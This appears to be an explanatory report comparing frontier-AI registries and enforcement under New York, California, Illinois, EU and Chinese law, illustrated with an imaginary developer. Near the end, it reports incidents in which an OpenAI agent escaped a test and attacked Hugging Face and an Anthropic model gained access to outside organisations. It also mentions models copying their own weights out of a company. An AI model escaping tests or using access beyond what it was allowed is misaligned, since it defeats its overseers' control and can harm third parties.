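The National Law Review treats the daily fine and the Attorney General's penalties as distinct provisions, and different offices do impose them, but the two may overlap. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that a developer must "transmit" under the law, and section 1428 allows other penalties on top of the daily fine. If a court accepted this reading, a developer that refused to register could owe up to $1 million in addition to a fine of $365,000. Even the combined amount would matter little to a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

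Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause applies only to *large* frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without facing either the $1 million penalty or the daily fine.

### The people who will enforce it

The state is still assembling DIGIT. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation were already working on the law, according to WRFA, and the state planned to add more full-time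 staff over the following months.

A small office could handle the registry. A handful of developers will each file a short form about every two years, and one person could check most of the entries against public records. Judging whether a company has followed a technical safety framework is much harder and requires people whom those same companies could hire.

The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026. Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up access, confirm that the person filing may act for the company, and submit their statement. The Paypers, a payments news site, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the portal. The state can act against companies that don't, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. The National Law Review's guide, published at the end of November, explains how to register but doesn't name any company that has.

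On November 17, a week after the portal opened, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. The unit was still recruiting attorneys in late November. It will have to divide its time between frontier developers and other matters, including companion chatbots, synthetic performers, data breaches and intimate images shared without consent. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also provide technical expertise to investigations across the Attorney General's office.

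Under this division of labour, the lawyers who can seek the large penalties don't receive the filings directly. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General, but it can decide not to. The ASSET Unit's other sources are published documents and what employees submit through the whistleblower portal.

Hochul wants to build on the act and has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. The Trump administration objects to what it calls a patchwork of state laws and has created a task force to challenge them.

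### A research centre without inside access

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The center will also help DIGIT review the developers' safety frameworks.

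Hochul presented the centre as a way to avoid taking companies at their word, but Engadget points out that it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act will increase what they disclose, but it won't give the centre's researchers access to unreleased models.

Engadget reports no reply from the state. The centre's work with DIGIT doesn't answer the objection, because the frameworks it will review are public anyway. A better reply is that researchers can learn a lot from a released model by attacking it themselves, whatever its developer has published. For example, they could check a claim that a chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons by trying to make it help. But such attacks wouldn't show how the company uses a more capable model in-house, or whether it ran the internal tests its framework promises.

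The law may offer a partial way around this. DIGIT can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government entities, and a centre at a state university might qualify as one. But DIGIT must restrict reports on internal use to authorised personnel, and it would have to decide whether academic researchers could be included. Even then, the researchers could read the developer's summary but could not test the model.

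## California and Illinois: public disclosure, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, a year ahead of New York's registry. It has no registry, and developers don't have to notify the state that they are covered. They publish their safety documents on their own websites and send certain reports confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that also requires a yearly outside audit and creates a registry.

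### What SB 53 makes binding

Large developers were publishing safety policies before any state required them to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. California's legislature acknowledges this practice in the findings at the start of SB 53 but says the reporting was too uneven to protect the public.

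The law's main change is that a large frontier developer must comply with its own published framework, so violating a commitment in it is illegal. The developer can change a commitment if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework covers the same ten subjects that New York later adopted, including how the company decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

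The transparency report for a new model can be part of a *system card*, the longer technical document that developers often publish at release. Sharing a model with another company mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment, so outside evaluators can test it before the developer publishes the report.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The law has no equivalent of New York's "reasonable belief" trigger, so a developer that investigates slowly has more room to delay reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce a yearly summary with combined figures and no names.

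Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks of using their models internally. They do this every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". In New York, the office has to agree to a different schedule. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues wrote their recommendations partly to fill this gap, and they weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind of information.

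Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and, unlike in New York, does not rise for repeat offences. The law excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

Governor Gavin Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him and objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the statute against ten principles on a four-level scale and finds only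 partial or vague alignment. It concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed.

### Protection for employees

Because the state has no inspectors, it depends heavily on people who work for the developers. SB 53 protects *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting.

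Suppose a member of the safety team at Ostrel, the imaginary developer, learns that the outside tests described in a transparency report never took place. She can call a state hotline. She can also report anonymously through the internal channel that every large developer must provide, and Ostrel must then update her every month on its investigation. Ostrel's officers and directors see such reports each quarter, except those that accuse them.

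If Ostrel fires her and she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the firing. Ostrel must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues and award her legal fees if she wins.

These protections are generous but cover few people. A programmer outside the safety team who noticed the same false claim would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Outside evaluators aren't covered either, because they aren't employees of the developer. The list of protected recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services. This is odd, because that office holds the reports an employee would be best placed to correct.

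### How the published documents score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. It doesn't test compliance with SB 53, but its two most recent editions fall on either side of the law's start. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies in December 2025 using sets of indicators, six of them for risk assessment. The overall scores of the five large US developers were:

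| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |

The companies below the top three had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, frameworks, and governance, including whistleblowing policies. SB 53 deals with all of these.

According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), all five had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that legal duties had some effect, but it doesn't show how much was due to California and how much to the EU. The frameworks were still weak, and some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear account of who makes decisions.

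Those omissions do not necessarily violate SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe how it approaches thresholds and outside assessment, but does not set numerical thresholds or require an independent auditor. A developer could therefore score badly on the index and still comply.

Some companies have also separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI reportedly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

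If courts accept this split, a developer could break its voluntary policy without breaking its duty to follow its framework. SB 53 would still forbid the developer from making materially false statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

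The Midas Project based its allegation on a comparison of OpenAI's promises with what the company had disclosed about the release. OpenAI's safety policy at the time, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

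OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

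The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

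The framework is public, so anyone can judge the dispute about its wording. The weakest part of OpenAI's defence seems to be how late it explained its interpretation. It could have amended the framework and published a justification, but it gave the explanation in a document about the model in question. A duty to keep a promise does little to constrain a developer if the developer can decide afterwards what the promise meant.

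In the dispute about autonomy, by contrast, outsiders can cite an earlier model's performance, but they can't see the internal evaluations or what the experts said about them.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. Nolan mentions no formal filing by the Midas Project. SB 53's public reporting channel covers only critical safety incidents, so a group that suspects a developer of violating its own framework can write to the Attorney General but has no right to an answer. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. Because the limit is $1 million per violation, a court would have to find several violations in the same release to reach that total.

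### A registry of auditors

Under AB 1405, which became law on September 9, 2026, California will register AI auditors, although it doesn't register AI developers. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

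An auditor registers by giving the agency the information the law specifies and paying a yearly fee. The agency publishes this information on its website and issues a registration number, which the auditor must include in its advertising. After each covered audit, the auditor gives the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the work followed the law.

Auditors must also be independent. They may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months.

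Any member of the public can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. Removal is a serious threat because a removed auditor can't legally sell covered audits in California. It is much more like revoking a doctor's license than like anything in New York's registry of developers. But an auditor's worst mistakes will often be in confidential work that only the auditor and client have seen, and neither has much reason to report them. The law partly addresses this by protecting whistleblowers on the auditor's staff.

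A registered auditor who is a licensed accountant in good standing can be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. If the agency finds that such an auditor broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. Large accounting firms might therefore answer mainly to their existing regulator.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but won't by itself lead to audits of frontier developers, because neither SB 53 nor any other Californian law currently requires them. CIO Dive reports that a companion measure, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

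### Illinois requires both audits and registration

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is called, uses the same definitions of frontier models and developers as California. It differs on several duties:

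| Subject | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | None | From January 1, 2027, renewed at least yearly |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Changes to the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer gives written notice | Agency must agree |
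| Outside audit | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which would help researchers compare claims across companies. Employees in Illinois can report directly to the state agency that receives the developers' filings, while California's list of recipients does not include the equivalent agency.

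#### How the audit works

The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit follows these steps:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read it on site and can restrict note-taking.
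3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General.

An audit like this could have gone further than the Midas Project did. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex could have asked for the autonomy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, then judged whether OpenAI followed its framework. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying whether developers follow their frameworks.

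Illinois neither chooses the auditor nor directs the work, so the audit falls short of full monitoring by the state. A developer that dislikes a strict report can hire a different auditor the next year, and banning payment by results doesn't remove an auditor's interest in being rehired. Illinois also has no register of approved auditors, although California's register could eventually help developers find a qualified one.

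The audit also measures compliance with a framework the developer wrote. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with detailed commitments, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Publication partly limits this, since readers can see how little the company promised. The audit covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, but not the sections on incident reporting and registration. Nobody has to check whether a developer concealed an incident, unless it comes up during the rest of the audit.

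Officials may see less than the auditor does, because the law entitles them to the report on request but the developer can make the same kinds of redactions as in the public version. The findings could also arrive late, since the law sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A breach in January 2028 might appear in a report that the developer receives that December and publishes in January 2029.

Some of these limits came out of the negotiations. The Daily Herald reports that amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified what the audit should include, who was qualified to do it and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

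#### The Illinois registry

SB 315 does require registration. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement and have paid a fee before it can work on a frontier model in Illinois or offer one there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this duty and the whistleblower rules start a year before the framework and audit duties.

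The registry section is a close copy of New York's, including the $1,000 daily fine, the omission of models and the undefined term "large frontier model". The main difference is that developers must renew their statements every year instead of every two years. As in New York, the agency must publish a list of developers that have filed but has no express power to remove a developer from it.

### Do public documents make a registry unnecessary?

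The case against a Californian registry is that readers already learn far more from the developers' websites than they would from a list of names and addresses. The Midas Project knew without a registry that OpenAI was a large frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan count perhaps five to ten such companies in the country, few enough for a reader to keep a list by hand, as METR does. The Office of Emergency Services also learns who many of them are when they submit their internal-use summaries.

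But METR's list may not match the group of companies SB 53 covers, because the list contains companies that chose to publish a policy, while the law applies according to computing and revenue. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index graded Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, none of which appeared among METR's twelve. The lists alone don't show whether such a company has stayed below 10^26 operations or has crossed the threshold and ignored the law.

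A registry built on self-registration wouldn't entirely solve this, because a developer that wrongly decides it is exempt will be missing from New York's and Illinois's lists too. Those states still gain a smaller advantage. A developer that files has accepted that the law covers it and given the state someone to contact, and failing to file is a separate offence that an official can prove without judging the quality of a safety document.

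California also requires transparency reports from frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which don't have to register in New York or Illinois. A well-funded start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model and uses it only in-house would be the hardest company to find. It wouldn't have to publish a framework or transparency report, send quarterly summaries or register in either state. Unless it had an incident to report, it could comply with all three states' laws without any of them knowing it existed.

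California can use the lists of large developers that New York and Illinois will publish in 2027. The three states use the same thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects their laws to act as a national standard because developers offer their models across the country. A Californian official could compare the names on the lists with the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services and ask any missing company why it hasn't sent one. A separate Californian list would therefore add little. The state would gain more from requiring audits, because its only prominent dispute so far depended on test results that outsiders couldn't see.

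## The European Union's notification duty and list of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act makes officials keep track of individual models, whereas New York and Illinois will list companies. Article 52 requires a *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, to notify the European Commission of any model with *systemic risk*, roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission must publish a list of these models. This system is closer to the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed than to anything in the US states.

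Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models under the Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and its AI Office does the day-to-day work. National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules.

### Which models have systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. This power could cover models like o1-mini, which are more capable than would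 be expected from the computing used to train them.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, and the EU has no revenue test. A start-up that earns too little to appear on New York's list would still have to notify the Commission if it sold its model in Europe. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and is reviewing it, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

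*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about what systemic risk is into the law as a flexible category, rather than resolving it. Most providers can ignore this uncertainty because they only have to count training operations. It matters when a provider disputes its classification, or when the Commission designates a model below the threshold.

The European Commission has settled some of the difficulties that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about counting training computing. Its answers to common questions tell providers to include the computing they used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. Providers can leave out the computing used to train the model that generated the data. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original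 training computing. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, and few modifications come near that today.

The Commission also treats every version of a model that a provider derives from the same large *pre-training run*, the long first stage of training, as one model. Developers therefore avoid the 20% tests that McKernon and colleagues proposed, but a provider could keep training a model until it was much more capable, then sell it under a new name without notifying the Commission again.

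Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened, because they don't know which training run a product descends from. The answer can also change a provider's compliance deadline. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the market before August 2, 2025, and a product launched today may legally count as one of those older models.

### Two weeks to notify

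The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission from the day the model meets the condition, or from the day the provider learns that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the condition, because they reserve computing capacity long before they use it and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large pre-training run starts.

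Suppose that on March 1 Ostrel, the imaginary developer, approves a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations. The run starts in April and ends in July, and Ostrel releases the model in October. Ostrel must notify the Commission by March 15, before training begins and about seven months before McKernon and colleagues would have required it to register. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the Commission's guidelines can require notification before training is complete.

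The notification must show that the model meets the condition. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that it must include the estimated amount of compute and how the provider estimated it. Providers can base the estimate on the model's architecture or on the hardware they use. They submit the notification through EU SEND, a confidential document platform.

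Ostrel's March figure can only be a forecast, so the short deadline makes the notification faster but somewhat less accurate. Article 52 sets no renewal date and does not expressly require a developer to correct its figure later. If Ostrel never files, the Commission may still designate the model, but only once it finds out about it.

#### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that a model above the threshold doesn't present systemic risk, for example by showing that it is far less capable than the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough evidence.

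A provider generally can't rely on good safeguards to argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk. A model that could help someone make a weapon still presents the risk even if its developer has trained it to refuse, and the Commission wants to know what the model could do without those protections. While the Commission considers the provider's arguments, the provider must comply with all the duties for models with systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties stop applying from that date.

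Providers of models that the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and they must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, they must wait another six months before asking again.

### The missing list

Under Article 52, the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. No such list appears to be public, although the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The article doesn't set a date for the first edition or specify what an entry should contain. Unlike the EU's register of lobbyists, it also gives outsiders no procedure for challenging an entry.

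The nearest public substitute is the list of companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. But Meta refused to sign, and any provider can sign whether or not it has a model with systemic risk, so the list doesn't show which models the Commission knows about.

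If the Commission publishes its list, a model's removal will normally mean that the Commission has accepted that the model doesn't present systemic risk. Removal would free the provider from the strictest duties, so it wouldn't work as a punishment. The Commission's sanctions are fines and restrictions on sales.

#### The database of high-risk systems

The Act also creates an EU database of *high-risk systems*, which readers could easily confuse with the list of models with systemic risk. The database covers AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement, regardless of how much computing went into them. It could include a small program that ranks job applicants, but not a frontier model with no high-risk use.

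Providers will have to register these systems before selling them, but in effect not until the high-risk rules apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports.

### Model reports under the Code of Practice

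The Commission learns that a model exists through notifications under Article 52. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, is meant to keep the AI Office informed about what the model can do. Providers that don't sign the Code must show in some other adequate way that they meet the Act's duties.

For each model with systemic risk, a signatory writes a *Model Report*. It describes the model, explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable, and sets out the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. The report should reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

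The Code's update duty has several parts:

- A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. This could be further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, or an incident.
- If the signatory is about to release a deliberate change of this kind, it must finish the update before the release.
- It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.
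- The AI Office should receive each update within five working days of its completion.

These duties cover much of what the notification does not. If Ostrel wants to give an old model new tools that let it break into computer networks, it does not have to notify the Commission again, but it should first assess the change and update its report. The weakness is that Ostrel decides whether the change is serious enough to require this. The six-month rule limits how long a bad decision can go unnoticed, at least for Ostrel's best models.

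Under the Code, signatories also keep technical documentation up to date and retain old versions. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, they usually have 14 days to answer a request for the documentation.

Incident reporting is broader in the EU than in the US states. The Commission considers it a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if a model copies its own weights out of the company, even if nobody is hurt. The Code gives signatories five days to report such a breach.

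### How evidence reaches the AI Office

Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and any further information it needs to check a provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the information isn't enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The Commission has been able to require access to models only since August 2. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in spring 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. The UK's AI Security Institute was already testing Mythos. It is less certain whether the Commission has the people to use its access to models well, although WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Office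 is gaining 38 staff.

Outsiders can prompt an investigation, but the route depends on who they are.

| Who has the evidence | Route | What it can concern | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Qualified alert | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the test for systemic risk | No |
| Company building on the model | Signed complaint | The provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
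| Person professionally connected to the provider | Whistleblower tool | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |
| Anyone else | General complaints tool | Certain AI systems, but not the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting by the end of July. Article 90 lets it send the Commission a *qualified alert*, which must identify a contact at the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the panel's suspicion. The panel can therefore point out a model that a provider failed to notify. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. The Commission decides what to do with an alert. No alert appears to have become public.

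#### Complaints from downstream providers

A *downstream provider* is a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model. Suppose that a software firm builds a scheduling assistant for hospitals on Ostrel's model, and Ostrel won't explain the model's known limitations. Under Article 89, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the firm can complain. Its complaint must contain:

1. the point of contact at Ostrel;
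2. the relevant facts;
3. the provisions it believes Ostrel broke, and why;
4. any other information it considers relevant.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that the firm must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. The Commission encourages supporting documents but doesn't require them. This firm has an easy case because it knows what it asked for and what Ostrel refused to send, but it would struggle to show that Ostrel had skipped a safety test.

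The firm must sign the complaint. The Commission promises to handle it confidentially, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused company can see the file to defend itself. A supplier the firm depends on would therefore know that the firm had accused it. The Commission will tell the firm if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit, but the published procedure sets no deadline for a decision.

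The Commission's complaint form also omits the duty to notify, which is in Article 52. Article 89 allows a complaint about any infringement of the Act, but the form covers only Articles 53 to 55. A firm that suspects Ostrel never notified the Commission of its model would have to file the complaint under the safety duties in Article 55.

A watchdog such as the Midas Project is worse placed to complain. It doesn't build products on OpenAI's models or work for OpenAI, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about model providers' duties. The group could write to the AI Office or try to interest a member of the scientific panel, but the Act gives it no formal right to complain about model providers.

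### Fines and the first information requests

For an intentional or negligent breach, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a provider that ignores a formal request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. For Ostrel, with revenue of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million, which New York's daily fine would take more than 160 years to reach. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

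The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

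Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission had sent AI developers two groups of questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, after they had failed to publish a summary of their training data or to answer informal questions.

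A company that ignores the first request gets another before it risks a fine for not replying, so the procedure can take a while. By October 11, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. No fine or finding of a breach appears to be public.

#### Models that are not yet on the market

In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

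Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) sets out the case that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If a model escapes during testing and its developer never meant to sell it, the duties to assess risks and report incidents may not apply.

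Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Commission's guidance partly supports her. It treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A test version would count as the same model as a product already on sale if they share a pre-training run. It is harder to say how the rules apply to a model from a new run that is used only for experiments. Its developer may have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of planning the model, but could argue that it owes no incident report when the model breaks out.

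### How much should be public

The Commission insists on public summaries of training data because they help copyright holders find out whether a developer has used their work. But it keeps notifications and complaints confidential, and in August it declined to name the companies it had questioned.

Developers have been slow to publish even what the Act requires. Euractiv found that many had given only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. OpenAI offered access to its cyber model to officials, who can keep what they learn confidential. The Code largely accommodates developers' preference for disclosing information to officials rather than the public. Signatories give the AI Office the full Model Report, but they publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercial secrets.

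Civil society groups such as the Future of Life Institute tend to want more information to be public. The Midas Project built its case against OpenAI on published documents, so a confidential Model Report would have been no use to it.

The missing list should be the easiest part of this disagreement to settle. For a model already on sale, an entry with its name and provider would reveal almost nothing that a competitor could use. It would show customers and researchers which models the Commission holds to the strictest duties, and somebody might notice that a model is missing. Entries for unreleased models would reveal more. From an entry based on Ostrel's March notification, rivals would learn months early what it planned to launch in October. The Commission could withhold such entries until release, and the trade-secrets clause in Article 52 seems to allow this.

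## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

China has kept a national registry of algorithms since March 2022, and it is the oldest national registry that covers AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the registry, which grew out of the agency's work supervising online content. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), officials worried that the news app Toutiao, which used algorithms to choose stories for its readers, threatened the Communist Party's ability to set a single narrative. The first rules therefore covered recommendation algorithms. In late 2022, new rules added *deep synthesis*, software that generates text, images, audio or video. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 added generative AI services such as chatbots.

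### Who files and when

The 2022 *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) require a provider to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The provisions do not define these phrases, but in practice regulators apply them to almost any generative AI service that the public can use.

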